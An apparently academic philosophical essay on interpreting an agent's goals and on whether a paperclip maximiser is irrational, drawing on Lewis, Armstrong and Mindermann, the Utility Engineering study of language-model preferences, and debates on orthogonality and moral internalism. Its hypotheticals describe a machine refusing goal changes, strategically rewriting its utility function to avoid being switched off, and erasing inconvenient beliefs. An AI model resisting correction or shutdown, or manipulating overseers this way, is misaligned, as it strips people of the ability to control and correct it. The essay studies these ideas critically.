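In the 1970s, the philosopher Donald Davidson considered a similar problem about language. Someone who hears an unknown language can't tell what a speaker means without knowing what she believes, or what she believes without knowing what she means. Davidson's answer, the principle of charity, was that an interpreter should take the speaker's beliefs to be mostly true and consistent by the interpreter's own standards. He thought interpretation required this, because if we took nearly everything she believed about rain to be false, we would have no grounds for thinking her beliefs were about rain.

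David Lewis extended the problem to desires. According to Stalnaker's *Lewis on intentionality*, Lewis's first work on the subject began as a response to Davidson. Its central character is Karl, whom Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* describes as an ordinary human being with ordinary beliefs and desires. We have to work out what Karl believes and wants, and we may use any fact about him except facts about his mind and what his words mean.

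An interpretation of Karl must at least fit his behaviour, so that what he does makes sense given the beliefs and desires we ascribe to him. Lewis (1983), in *New Work for a Theory of Universals*, argues that fit is not enough. We can see why from the factory-builder. Once its clips leave the factory, it never sees them again. Either someone stores them safely or someone melts them down, and nothing the builder sees or does will differ between the two. Here are two interpretations:

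| | Clips stored | Clips melted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible interpretation | probability 0.9, utility 1,000 | probability 0.1, utility 0 | 900 |
| Perverse interpretation | probability 0.1, utility 0 | probability 0.9, utility 1,000 | 900 |

On the perverse interpretation, the builder expects someone to melt its clips and wants this to happen. Both interpretations give the same expected utility, so they fit its behaviour equally well, and both make it a perfect maximiser. Lewis's general argument also swaps the probabilities and utilities of worlds that the agent could never tell apart.

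Lewis therefore adds a principle of charity, which he also calls a principle of humanity. We should prefer an interpretation that gives Karl attitudes we would consider reasonable in someone who had lived his life. If people have deceived him, we should expect him to have false beliefs. Suppose Karl knows he was born on a Tuesday. He would act the same way if he had a basic desire for long life or if he had a basic desire for long life unless he was born on a Monday, in which case he wants to live for an even number of weeks. Under Lewis's principle, we should prefer to attribute the first desire to him.

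The Monday desire is gerrymandered, because it groups together lives that have little in common. Lewis thinks some properties are objectively more natural than others, and that an interpretation is correct partly because it ascribes thoughts about fairly natural ones. He compares adding with "quadding", an invented operation that matches addition for small numbers but gives 5 if either number is above a certain limit. A pupil who has only worked with small numbers has done nothing to show which operation she intends. Lewis says she intends to add, because adding large numbers is more like what she did before.

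This seems to make strange goals hard to recognise, but not impossible. Lewis says that someone could intend to quadd. She might announce that she was taking it up to tease philosophers, and then do it. Charity creates a presumption in favour of the ordinary interpretation, which she can overturn by saying or doing something that interpretation can't easily explain.

Making as many paperclips as possible is a much less strange goal than Karl's Monday desire. It is alien but simple and natural, whereas a goal of making clips until the thousandth day and staples afterwards would be gerrymandered. In a human being, the paperclip goal is suspect because we can't see why anyone with a human life would want only that. We would go on looking for a further purpose, as Anscombe's listener does with the saucer of mud. It is harder to say what would be reasonable for a machine that has spent its whole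 existence making clips, so the presumption against the goal should be weaker in its case.

The builder's behaviour could also overturn the interpretation that it is a friend of the villagers. Suppose it guards their well for exactly as long as it needs their labour, and turns down every chance to help them that would mean making even one fewer clip. We could keep inventing special circumstances to explain why a friend would do this, but after a while that interpretation would fit the behaviour much worse than the simpler one, that the builder values only clips.

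Davidson's principle of charity sets a stricter limit, because he thinks we can make sense of another mind only against a background of agreement. But the builder agrees with us about steel, wire and wells. It also wants working machines and a reliable power supply, as we would if someone paid us by the clip. If an agent's beliefs, reasoning and goals were *all* alien, we would have nowhere to start in interpreting it, and we might reasonably doubt that it had goals at all. So charity may limit how alien an agent can be overall, but still allow its only terminal goal to be paperclips.

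### One behaviour, many goals

Lewis's perverse interpretation still assumes that the agent chooses well by its own standards. If the agent might choose badly, we have far more interpretations to consider. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, study this problem because engineers want machines to learn people's preferences by watching them, and people make systematic mistakes.

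They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores what it might do, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner contains all the agent's rationality, biases and blunders. If $R$ is the reward, $p$ the planner and $\pi$ the agent's policy, meaning what it would do in every situation, then a possible explanation of the policy is any pair for which

$$p(R)=\pi$$

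Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows the whole policy. Watching the agent for longer would therefore add nothing.

For the factory-builder, whose policy is always to choose the project with more expected clips, all the following pairs work:

| Planner | Reward | What the builder is like |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses the highest expected reward | 1 for each clip | It wants clips and chooses perfectly |
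| Chooses the lowest expected reward | Minus 1 for each clip | It wants as few clips as possible and always chooses wrongly |
| Chooses the project with more expected clips, whatever the reward | 0 for everything | It wants nothing |
| Chooses the highest expected reward but overlooks wells | 1 for each clip, minus 500 for a poisoned well | It cares about the villagers and blunders |

With the perverse planner, the factory scores minus 800 and the workshop minus 700, so the builder chooses the factory because it has the lower score. The general reason is that reversing both the planner and the reward cancels out. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward as its opposite, then

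$$(-p)(-R)=p(-(-R))=p(R)$$

Armstrong and Mindermann show that such pairs always exist by using an even cruder reward, which gives 1 for whatever the agent does and 0 for everything else, much like Shah's utility function. They also prove that *any* reward function is compatible with any policy, because we can pair it with a planner that produces the policy whatever the reward is.

The four systems in the table would all build the same factory, but they deserve very different verdicts. An instrumentalist would call the perfect clip-maker rational and the perverse one about as irrational as an agent can be. The builder that wants nothing is neither rational nor irrational, because it has no ends. The blunderer means well by the villagers, and they could reasonably try to correct its mistake.

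A wrong guess could also do a lot of harm. A neighbour who delivered free wire would help the perfect clip-maker but frustrate the perverse one. Armstrong and Mindermann show that if we know nothing about how an agent plans, any policy we follow on its behalf will be at least half as bad as the worst possible mistake under some reward function the agent might have.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

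It is natural to reply that most of these explanations are absurdly complicated. Scientists face countless theories that fit their data, and they usually prefer simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann test this idea by measuring the complexity of an explanation as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Their argument has the following steps:

1. Any pair that explains a policy also gives us the policy, because we only have to run the planner on the reward. So no pair can be much simpler than the policy itself.
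2. From the policy, a few more lines of code give us a planner that ignores its reward, or a reward of 1 for whatever the agent does. So the pairs built in this way are among the simplest.
3. Reversing the sign of both planner and reward also takes very little code. So a pair and its reversal are about equally complex.
4. The explanation of human behaviour that we would accept as reasonable is probably much more complex than the policy, so a preference for simplicity would count against it.

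They prove the first three steps, assuming a reasonable programming language. (Someone could invent a language in which the single digit 0 stood for the right explanation, which would then be the simplest.) The last step is a conjecture, which they support with several arguments. A reasonable account of a person has to state how large each of her biases is. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and sometimes change their minds when someone argues with them. And thousands of years of work on human rationality have not produced a simple method for separating what people want from the mistakes they make.

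The last step is much less plausible for the factory-builder, because it has no human biases to describe. Counting clips and choosing the highest number takes very little code, so the true explanation may be as simple as any. Simplicity also gives the villagers some reason to reject the blunderer, since that explanation adds a concern for wells and then a fault that cancels it. But it gives them almost no reason to prefer the perfect clip-maker to the perverse one. The perfect clip-maker takes slightly less code because it has no minus signs, and even that might not hold in a language whose basic instruction was "choose the lowest".

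In practice, nobody would take the perverse explanation seriously. Armstrong and Mindermann agree that people routinely judge each other's preferences and often reach the same conclusions. They infer that we must share "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that we can't have learned these from observation alone. Charity, the presumption that agents mostly do what serves their ends, is one such assumption, and it excludes the perverse clip-maker. Lewis's preference for natural properties doesn't, because "as few clips as possible" is just as natural as "as many".

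If we identify the builder's goal by assuming that it chooses good means, the instrumentalist can't then present its choice of good means as a discovery. We can still find particular mistakes. If the builder takes the project with more expected clips 999 times and then once takes the one with fewer, it is more sensible to say that it slipped than that its goal has one exception. But this method could never show that its whole pattern of choices was a mistake.

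### Design, internal workings and new situations

The result concerns what we can infer from a policy, and it doesn't show that an agent has no definite goal. If preferences only summarise choices, as formalists hold, no fact makes one row of our table correct rather than another. If preferences are real states of the agent, we can look for them inside it.

In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, a very strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat, but he has been betting confidently. Alice calls, meaning that she matches his bet and they compare hands. Two explanations fit her call. She may want Bob's money and believe from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want Bob himself and hope to flatter him by losing, because his confidence has convinced her that he has the better hand.

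But suppose we could read the program that Alice follows. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. Another estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is *below* a half. Alice wants money if she follows the first version, and Bob if she follows the second. We can infer her goal this way only if the parts of the program mean what their labels suggest. A variable called "chance of winning" might track something else, and a human brain has no labels.

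An engineer could examine the factory-builder in the same way. If she found a stored penalty of 500 for a poisoned well, and a fault that stopped the planner from reading it, she would have good evidence of a blunder. If she found no trace of the villagers in anything that affected its choices, a blunder would be much harder to believe. The sign of the reward might still puzzle her, because a program that counts clips and picks the highest number may be the same machine as one that counts them as negative and picks the lowest, just written differently. The sign would matter if the score also had another use. For example, if the machine repaired its planner whenever its score was low, the perverse clip-maker would repair itself and the perfect one wouldn't.

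The designer's intentions are also evidence, but they don't settle what the agent wants. Armstrong and Mindermann note that human goals are certainly not the same as evolution's. A couple who choose not to have children need not be making a mistake about their own goals, even if natural selection shaped their desires by favouring people who left descendants. Similarly, an engineer might try to build a machine that cares about villagers and end up with one that cares only about clips.

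Watching the agent in new situations can help too. The villagers could show the builder what the poison does and see whether it changes its plans. A machine that had overlooked the well might change them, but the paperclip maximiser would carry on because it already knew about the well. We could also watch what Alice does when she knows Bob's hand. The theorem still applies, because the policy already includes what the agent would do in those situations. The test is informative only if we assume that agents with better information make fewer mistakes. That seems very reasonable, and a much weaker assumption than that the agent is already rational.

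### Utilities measured in language models

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the goals of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They wrote 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They asked 18 open-source and 5 proprietary models which of two outcomes they would prefer, and told them to answer only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions and swapped the order of the options, because a model may tend to pick whichever comes first.

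The models did not always give the same answer, so the researchers treated the utility of each outcome as varying randomly around an average. If outcomes $x$ and $y$ have average utilities $\mu_x$ and $\mu_y$ and variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_y^2$, the probability that a model chooses $x$ is

$$P(x \succ y)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_x-\mu_y}{\sqrt{\sigma_x^2+\sigma_y^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ converts a score on the standard bell curve into a probability. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose $x$ about 84% of the time.

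These utilities fitted the larger models better than the smaller ones. The chance that three preferences formed a cycle was below 1% for the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at its expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time.

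Unlike Shah's trivial function, these utilities could have fit poorly, because the researchers attached them to outcomes that appear in many different comparisons. The fit was in fact poorer for small models. The researchers also found that a simple formula applied to a large model's internal activity could predict its utilities fairly well. This is some evidence that the model represents the utilities, though a system can contain information that doesn't guide its choices.

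An agent's reward (what it values) is harder to separate from its planner (how it chooses). Mazeika and colleagues estimated how utility grows with the number of lives saved for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and calculated that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They add that, when asked outright, the model may deny valuing one country's people more than another's. They take the choices to reveal its real values and the denial to conceal them. But perhaps the denial is accurate, and the forced choices reflect some irrelevant association with the names of countries. The model couldn't answer that the two outcomes were equally good, so even a small bias could tip its answers the same way each time.

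The formula treats a model's errors as random noise around its true utilities, so it counts any *systematic* error as part of what the model values. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this assumption too strong for human beings. It also leaves the open questions hard to interpret. When a model chooses a painting that doesn't have the highest measured utility, it may have failed to pursue its goal, or the measurement of that goal may be wrong.

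These are not clear examples of alien goals either. Larger models had utilities more similar to one another's, and Mazeika and colleagues suggest that this is because the models learned from overlapping text. A model that weighs lives unequally still gives weight to something humans value, even if it distributes that weight badly.

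## Whether knowledge or reflection should change the maximiser's goal

Even if the villagers learn that the factory-builder wants only paperclips, they may still hope that its goal will change. People's goals often change as they learn and reflect, and a machine clever enough to run a factory could surely learn why a village needs a well. Whether the maximiser would change its goal is a question about how a certain kind of machine behaves. It is separate from whether keeping the goal would be irrational, though people often confuse arguments about the two.

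### Gandhi and the pill

Yudkowsky imagines someone offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses, because he doesn't want people to die and he knows that he would kill people if he took it. He might be glad afterwards that he had taken the pill, but he makes the decision with the values he has before taking it.

For the same reason, the factory-builder would refuse a change that made it kinder. Suppose an engineer offers to rewrite it so that it also subtracts 500 for a poisoned well. It predicts that if rewritten, it would build the workshop and make 700 clips. If it refuses, it will build the factory and can expect 800. The rewritten machine would approve of its own choice, but the present machine compares the two futures by their clips alone, so it refuses. It would accept only if the engineer also offered it more than 100 clips.

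Bostrom calls this goal-content integrity and includes it among the instrumental goals that almost any agent would have. Gallow's *Instrumental Convergence?* likewise lists preserving one's desires among the means that supposedly serve a wide range of ends. The argument applies only to terminal goals, since instrumental goals change with the agent's beliefs.

It also explains why the villagers would find the builder so hard to persuade. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, imagine a person whose body a maximiser is about to turn into paperclips. If the maximiser had made a mistake in its sums, she could save herself by pointing it out. Otherwise, she would need to explain why sparing her would eventually lead to more paperclips.

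Bostrom allows that an agent may sometimes have reason to change its terminal goals. It may have a terminal goal about its own goals, such as becoming more compassionate. It may save storage by discarding a part of its utility function that covers situations that will almost never arise. And other agents may treat it better if it has goals that they like or can trust.

### Changing the goal for the sake of paperclips

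Miller and colleagues develop this last exception with the story of a paperclip maximiser that reaches human-level intelligence and realises that its programmers will probably switch it off. It considers promising to look after their interests, but the programmers know it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was safe. It therefore rewrites its utility function to give their desires as much weight as paperclips.

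For example, suppose the villagers can read the builder's program, and there is a 50% chance that they will switch it off before it makes anything if it still cares only about clips. If it keeps its goal, it can expect to make 0.5 × 800 = 400 clips. If it rewrites itself to care about the well, they will leave it alone and it will make 700 clips in the workshop. That is 300 more *by its original measure*, so it makes the change. It would do so whenever keeping its goal carried more than a 12.5% chance of being switched off.

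According to Miller and colleagues, an agent will usually make such a change only if three conditions hold:

- it expects to do better by its old utility function;
- it cares how other agents will treat it;
- those agents can at least partly observe its utility function.

A machine much more powerful than anyone around it doesn't meet the second condition, so it will keep its goal. Machines competing fiercely with their equals might give up nearly all their original goals. Miller and colleagues therefore distinguish a strong version of the orthogonality thesis, that nearly any goal can go with nearly any level of intelligence in *every* environment, from a weak version, that each combination can exist in *some* environment. Their argument, if right, refutes only the strong version.

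A threat can have the same effect as a promise. Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, imagines that an even more powerful machine kidnaps a paperclip maximiser and orders it to care about ecosystems instead. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip it can find. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a mountain of $10^{17}$ paperclips. The maximiser compares the numbers and rewrites its goal. (Häggström notes that this may not work on an agent that follows functional decision theory, a controversial approach designed partly to make agents immune to blackmail.)

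A series of such changes can also end badly. In another of Miller and colleagues' examples, a paperclip maximiser forms an alliance with a machine that wants thumbtacks, and each rewrites itself to value both equally. They then meet a stronger machine that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips, and it threatens war unless they adopt its values. By their new measure, the extra thumbtacks from peace outweigh the loss of every paperclip, so they agree. The original maximiser has made each change voluntarily, yet it ends up wanting to rid the universe of paperclips. It could have prevented this by making itself refuse any later change that was worse by its first utility function, but then its ally would have had less reason to trust it.

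Each of these machines changes its goal because it expects the change to bring about more of whatever it wants at the time, not because it has learned that paperclips are worthless. Such cases are important for predicting what a maximiser will do, but they don't count against its goal, just as a bribe to give up a belief doesn't count against the belief.

### The timing problem

*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes the assumption, usual among defenders of goal-content integrity, that an agent would be making a mistake if it gave up its goal for nothing. The case for goal preservation is supposed to rely only on instrumental rationality, and not on reasons for choosing one end over another. But the paper argues that abandoning a goal is not a failure to take a required means to any goal the agent *has*.

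A critic in the discussion of Southan's LessWrong post of the same name simplifies one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which will take two days. She knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button on the first day. She paints all day and doesn't press the button. The next day she doesn't paint, but she no longer wants the wall to be blue. There seems to be no time at which she has the goal and neglects the means to it.

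The critic thinks Marian goes wrong when she decides not to press the button. She still wants the wall to be blue, and she knows it won't be unless she keeps wanting this, so pressing the button is a necessary means to her end. Southan and colleagues call this the delay objection. They agree that it would normally be irrational to deprive oneself of a means one will need later. They make an exception when the means is having the goal, because by the time the goal goes unachieved, the agent no longer wants it.

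Another commenter under Southan's post compares two kinds of agent. Let $V_0$ be the agent's utility function now, $V_t$ the one it will have at time $t$, and $s_t$ the state of the world at that time. One agent maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_t V_0(s_t)$$

and another maximises the expected value of

$$\sum_t V_t(s_t).$$

The agent with the first formula judges the whole future by its present goal, so it refuses Gandhi's pill. An agent with the second would like to rewrite itself immediately to want something very easy to get. Southan replies that the paper's argument doesn't depend on any particular utility function. The paper's conclusion is only that agents would not be instrumentally irrational if they abandoned their goals, not that they will abandon them.

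The critic is right about the paperclip maximiser. It wants paperclips to exist, rather than to succeed at whatever it wants at the time, so the first formula describes it. If it gave up its goal and made nothing, it would be choosing 0 expected clips over 800, which is worse according to the utility function it has when it chooses. Expected utility theory counts that choice as a mistake, even if no one regrets it afterwards.

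However, the ordinary norm of taking the means to one's ends may be less strict. Someone who is learning the flute and decides to give it up doesn't seem to make an error about means, even though giving up is a very bad way of learning the flute. If Southan and colleagues are right about such agents, a machine could want paperclips, drop the goal for no reason, and still be instrumentally rational, though it wouldn't be a maximiser. One might object that the learner must have stopped wanting to play before she decided to stop, so she didn't give up a goal she still had.

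Southan adds that people often have another reason to keep a goal, which is that losing it would make their lives go worse. A machine without well-being lacks this reason. Even if it is permissible for the machine to drop its goal, though, it doesn't follow that it *ought* to.

### Two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think writers on AI have too readily assumed that a very intelligent machine would leave its goal unexamined. They start from a common argument that AI could cause human extinction. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control, and its second is the orthogonality thesis. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each.

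On their reading, the premise about losing control concerns *general* intelligence, the kind humans have, which includes asking whether a goal is worth pursuing. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. If we use the general sense throughout, they think the orthogonality thesis becomes doubtful, since people do reflect on their goals and revise them. Using the instrumental sense throughout leaves it unclear why the machine would threaten humanity, since a program can play Go far better than any human and still have no information about the world beyond the board.

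A Go-playing program would have to think about much more than Go to become dangerous. It might realise that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, or that killing everyone would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of these thoughts would never think that an honest win is more honourable than a bribed one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They consider any line between the two sets of thoughts arbitrary.

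They illustrate general intelligence with an army general, who may decide to lose a battle to win the war, and with an adult who lets a child win at chess. But the general gives up the battle for a goal she already had, and the adult already cares more about the child's enjoyment than about winning. Neither example shows an agent discovering that its *only* terminal goal is worthless, which is what the villagers need from the maximiser.

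Häggström replies that the argument requires only instrumental intelligence. He accepts that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its terminal goal, since otherwise it would lack an ability that humans have. It might sometimes do so, though nobody knows how often. But to decide whether caring about ecosystems would be better than making paperclips, the machine needs a standard for comparing goals. Its goal is still to make paperclips, so it judges each option by how many paperclips would result, and keeps the goal it has.

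The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the machine couldn't replace this narrow standard with a more fundamental one. Häggström answered that its goal would then never have been simply to make paperclips, but something like making paperclips until it found a worthier goal. This answer makes the prediction true by definition, but it doesn't show that a capable machine could have such a fixed goal. Häggström later admits that his answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that such stable goals are possible.

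On the thoughts about honour and killing, Häggström distinguishes being able to *consider* a claim from being able to conclude that it is *true*. A more intelligent machine should be less likely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese. He says it should also be less likely to conclude that, other things being equal, killing all humans has negative utility. For a machine that cares only about Go, "negative utility" means fewer wins, so the claim is false.

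This is a fair answer about the word "utility", which decision theorists do define by the agent's preferences. It works less well for "some goals are better than others". Müller and Cannon use "better" in its ordinary sense, so a machine that always took it to mean "leads to more wins at Go" would be considering a different claim.

Häggström considers whether there might be a standard that does not depend on the machine's goal. Reflection would lead any sufficiently intelligent machine to act morally if there were objective moral truths, any such machine could discover them, and any machine that knew them would act on them. He calls this combination of conditions the Moral Realism Tall Order. He is sceptical of it, but thinks we should give it some probability and therefore consider a catastrophe somewhat less likely.

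Häggström suggests that humans change their goals so often partly because we are confused about what we want, whereas the maximiser knows what it wants and is not distracted from it. He says that one of the best human approximations to this dedication is a drug addict who robs his mother to buy heroin. The comparison supports his prediction that the maximiser would keep its goal, but it does little to defend the maximiser's rationality, since many people would call the addict's single-mindedness irrational.

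### Moral understanding and motivation

If moral thinking and other thinking depended on the same abilities, a machine that was very good at one could hardly be very bad at the other. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant facts may have a common root. Railton points to the cognitive deficits of psychopaths in support. If he is right, engineers might be unable to remove a machine's moral sensitivity without also damaging its ability to solve problems.

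Dung replies that the orthogonality thesis is about goals, not moral reasoning. A superintelligent machine might answer moral questions better than anyone else, and write excellent papers on ethics, without caring about morality. If its only terminal goal is to make paperclips, moral knowledge gives it a new motive only when acting morally would produce more paperclips.

Humans sometimes change their final goals after reflecting on them, and Dung offers two possible reasons why a machine might not. Perhaps its desire for paperclips is like our basic drives for food and oxygen, which we don't revise either. Or perhaps machines, unlike humans, get their goals by a process that is independent of their reasoning. Dung notes that engineers can use reinforcement learning to train a system on more or less any reward. Some systems trained on video games have learned to score points in ways that make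 no sense as play, such as moving endlessly in circles.

Those systems became very skilful without any sign of noticing that going round in circles is pointless, but they only had to understand a game. Dung leaves open whether a system could learn to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems whatever reward it was trained on. If only some rewards can produce that general ability, then having it would place some limits on a system's goals.

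*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) draws on biology to object to the picture of an intelligent agent as an optimiser with one overriding goal. Living things have many conflicting values, and this makes them more robust because one concern checks another before it leads to an extreme. Language models also learn from texts that express a great variety of human goals and values. A machine with so many concerns might well change its plans on learning about the well, because the news would bear on something it already cared about. This makes a pure paperclip maximiser a less likely product of evolution or of training on human writing. But the argument does not show that such a maximiser, if someone built one, would be irrational to keep its goal.

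Some moral realists disagree. They argue that a machine capable of taking over the world would know calculus and would know that there can be no married bachelors. It could not learn such truths just by looking, so it must be able to reason its way to them, and they see no reason why it would then miss the truth about what is worth doing. They add that humans worked out that pain on a Tuesday matters as much as pain on a Wednesday, even though natural selection shaped us to reproduce. In their view, a machine that could think far better than we can should see that paperclips are not worth making.

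The comparison with mathematics is weaker than it looks. A machine with false beliefs about calculus will sooner or later contradict itself or build a factory that falls down. But a machine can be wrong about what is worth doing and still be consistent and make just as many paperclips. If reasoning mainly removes inconsistencies, a machine that starts with alien values may become more coherent without getting any closer to ours. A realist can accept this and still call its goal irrational. Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays lacks neither intelligence nor information, but his indifference is still strange.

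The realists could still hope that moral knowledge would motivate the machine if it acquired it. The strong form of moral internalism says that anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something has a reason or is motivated to do it. Dung reports a 2020 survey in which about 65% of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accepted or leaned towards moral realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism.

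But Dung argues that internalism doesn't protect the villagers. It is a claim about when we can say that someone has made a moral judgement, not about what such judgements will cause her to do. Suppose a professor of ethics gives excellent moral advice but has no inclination to follow it. A strong internalist will say that the professor doesn't sincerely judge that she ought to do what she recommends, or that she lacks the concept. The internalist can say the same about a machine that announces that killing is wrong while turning people into paperclips, but denying that the machine has made a sincere moral judgement doesn't stop it from killing.

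Many internalists accept only a weaker, conditional claim, for instance that moral judgements motivate anyone who is practically rational. Dung points out that a superintelligent machine may not meet the condition, which is a good reason not to rely on its moral judgements to restrain it. But if the condition is practical rationality, a maximiser that sincerely judges that it ought to spare the well, yet feels no pull towards sparing it, is irrational.

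Strong internalism has nearly the opposite effect. On that view, a machine that has no motivation to spare the well hasn't sincerely judged that it ought to, so it cannot be ignoring its own judgment.

### Believing that a goal is worthless

Suppose a maximiser sincerely comes to believe that paperclips are worthless and that the well matters. It concludes that it ought, all things considered, to build the workshop, but it builds the factory anyway. Many philosophers think rationality requires us to intend what we believe we ought to do, a requirement they often call enkrasia. The machine violates this requirement. Its own attitudes conflict, so an instrumentalist who accepts requirements of coherence might agree that the machine is irrational without taking any view about the value of paperclips.

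Believing that paperclips are worthless would not by itself make the machine irrational for pursuing them. Someone may admit that parsley on the moon would do no good and still wish for it, and we don't call that irrational if nothing more important is at stake. To be irrational, the machine must also believe that it ought to do something else.

One could connect the two more tightly by saying that a rational agent desires each thing exactly as strongly as it believes the thing to be good. Reflection would then change the maximiser's goal automatically, because it would want the factory less as it grew more doubtful that the factory was good. David Lewis used decision theory to try to refute this idea in *Desire as Belief* (1988).

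Let $A$ be the proposition that the factory gets built, and $G_A$ the proposition that it would be good if it did. For simplicity, suppose that things are either good, with a value of 1, or not good, with a value of 0. If $C$ gives the machine's probabilities and $V(A)$ the strength of its desire for $A$, the proposal is that

$$V(A)=C(G_A).$$

Lewis used Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory, in which the value of $A$ is an average over all the fully detailed ways $w$ in which $A$ could be true, weighted by how likely each is if $A$ is true:

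$$V(A)=\sum_w C(w\mid A)\,V(w).$$

A short version of the argument goes like this:

1. The machine learns that at least one of $A$ and $G_A$ is true, and nothing else. This rules out only the ways in which both are false.
2. Every way in which $A$ could be true is still possible, and their probabilities relative to each other have not changed. So $V(A)$ stays the same, provided that the machine values each fully detailed outcome as it did before.
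3. The probability of $G_A$ goes up, because the machine has ruled out only cases in which $G_A$ is false. (This holds as long as $G_A$ had some probability to begin with, and so did the cases that have gone.)
4. So if $V(A)$ and $C(G_A)$ were equal before, they are not equal now.

Suppose the machine starts with the probabilities in this table. The right column shows what happens when it learns that either the factory will be built or building it would be good.

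| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Built, and good if built | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| Built, and not good if built | 0.3 | 0.429 |
| Not built, but good if built | 0.2 | 0.286 |
| Not built, and not good if built | 0.3 | 0 |

At first, the probability that the factory would be good is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The average value of the cases in which it gets built is 0.2 ÷ 0.5, also 0.4, so the machine's desire matches its belief. Afterwards, the probability that the factory would be good is 0.4 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.57, but the average value of the cases in which it gets built is still 0.4. The machine's desire no longer matches its belief, even though it has reasoned correctly from its evidence.

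Huw Price, in *Defending Desire-as-Belief* (1989), proposed a different equation. How much an agent desires $A$ should match how likely it thinks $A$ is to be good *given that A is true*:

$$V(A)=C(G_A\mid A).$$

In the example, this probability is 0.4 both before and after, so the problem disappears. Lewis replied in a 1996 sequel that this amounts to giving every agent the same basic desire, that things be good, and letting its beliefs guide that desire in the way Humeans already accept. If so, Price's equation might describe a rational agent, but it would not explain how belief alone could produce a desire in an agent that at first wanted only paperclips. A critic of the maximiser would need a separate argument that every rational agent must want things to be good.

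In *Desire Beyond Belief* (2004), Alan Hájek and Philip Pettit look for a gap in the argument. They suggest that "good" may be indexical, so what it refers to depends partly on the agent's state of mind, much as what "here" refers to depends on where the speaker is. After the machine learns something, "it would be good if the factory were built" may therefore express a new proposition. The old proposition's probability has risen to 0.57, but the new one's could be 0.4. This blocks the proof, but it may not help the villagers. If what is good depends partly on the agent's state of mind, a machine that wants only paperclips might be right to think that paperclips are good.

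Richard Bradley and Christian List, in *Desire-as-Belief Revisited* (2009), question the proviso in step 2 that the machine goes on valuing each detailed outcome as before. Opponents of Hume have no reason to accept this proviso, because they believe that learning what is good can change what an agent wants for its own sake. They are right that the proof assumes a Humean view of learning. But their reply is less convincing in the example, where the machine's desire can rise to 0.57 only if it values at least one kind of outcome with a factory more than before, and it has learned nothing that should make it do so.

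Even if all these replies failed, Lewis's result would not refute a more modest requirement, that an agent should give no value to something it is sure is worthless. Step 3 needs $G_A$ to have a nonzero probability. If the machine is *certain* that the factory would not be good, no evidence of this kind can raise that probability from 0, and the machine can consistently have no desire for the factory. Nor would the result refute enkrasia, which connects intentions to beliefs about what one ought to do and does not set the strength of every desire.

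But the machine can follow such a rule without becoming kinder. If it believes it ought to spare the well but intends to poison it, it could remove the conflict by changing its intention or by erasing the belief. A machine that can edit its own memory and still chooses whatever produces the most clips will erase the belief, because changing its intention would mean making 100 fewer clips. Its beliefs and intentions will then no longer conflict, though it will know less than before if the evidence supported the belief.

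## Whether the two verdicts conflict

A machine that erases an inconvenient belief about the well becomes coherent again, but it is no more responsive to the villagers' need than before. Many philosophers now assess coherence and responsiveness to reasons separately. They would say that the factory-builder is structurally rational, because its attitudes fit together, but substantively irrational, because it ignores strong reasons to spare the well. Instrumentalists could then be right about its structural rationality and their critics about its substantive irrationality.

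### One choice assessed in two ways

In *Immorality and Irrationality*, Worsnip defends this pair of verdicts for grossly immoral acts in general, meaning acts where the moral considerations against them outweigh everything in their favour. He counts maximising expected utility as a structural norm, which building the factory satisfies. He makes an exception for blamelessly ignorant agents, as Lois was about her fish. The builder knows about the well but may not know that it matters. Worsnip doesn't excuse ignorance that comes from "brute insensitivity to what is morally salient", which is a fair description of the builder's.

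He thinks that some famous arguments against moral reasons depend on confusing the two kinds of rationality. Philippa Foot argued in 1972 that moral rules are like rules of etiquette. The rule that one should answer a third-person invitation in the third person applies even to people who don't care about it, but it gives them no reason to obey. Foot thought the same was true of morality, because a man who rejects it "can be convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency". Worsnip reconstructs her argument like this:

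1. If morality gave everyone reasons, it would always be irrational to violate it.
2. It is not always irrational to violate it.
3. So morality does not give everyone reasons.

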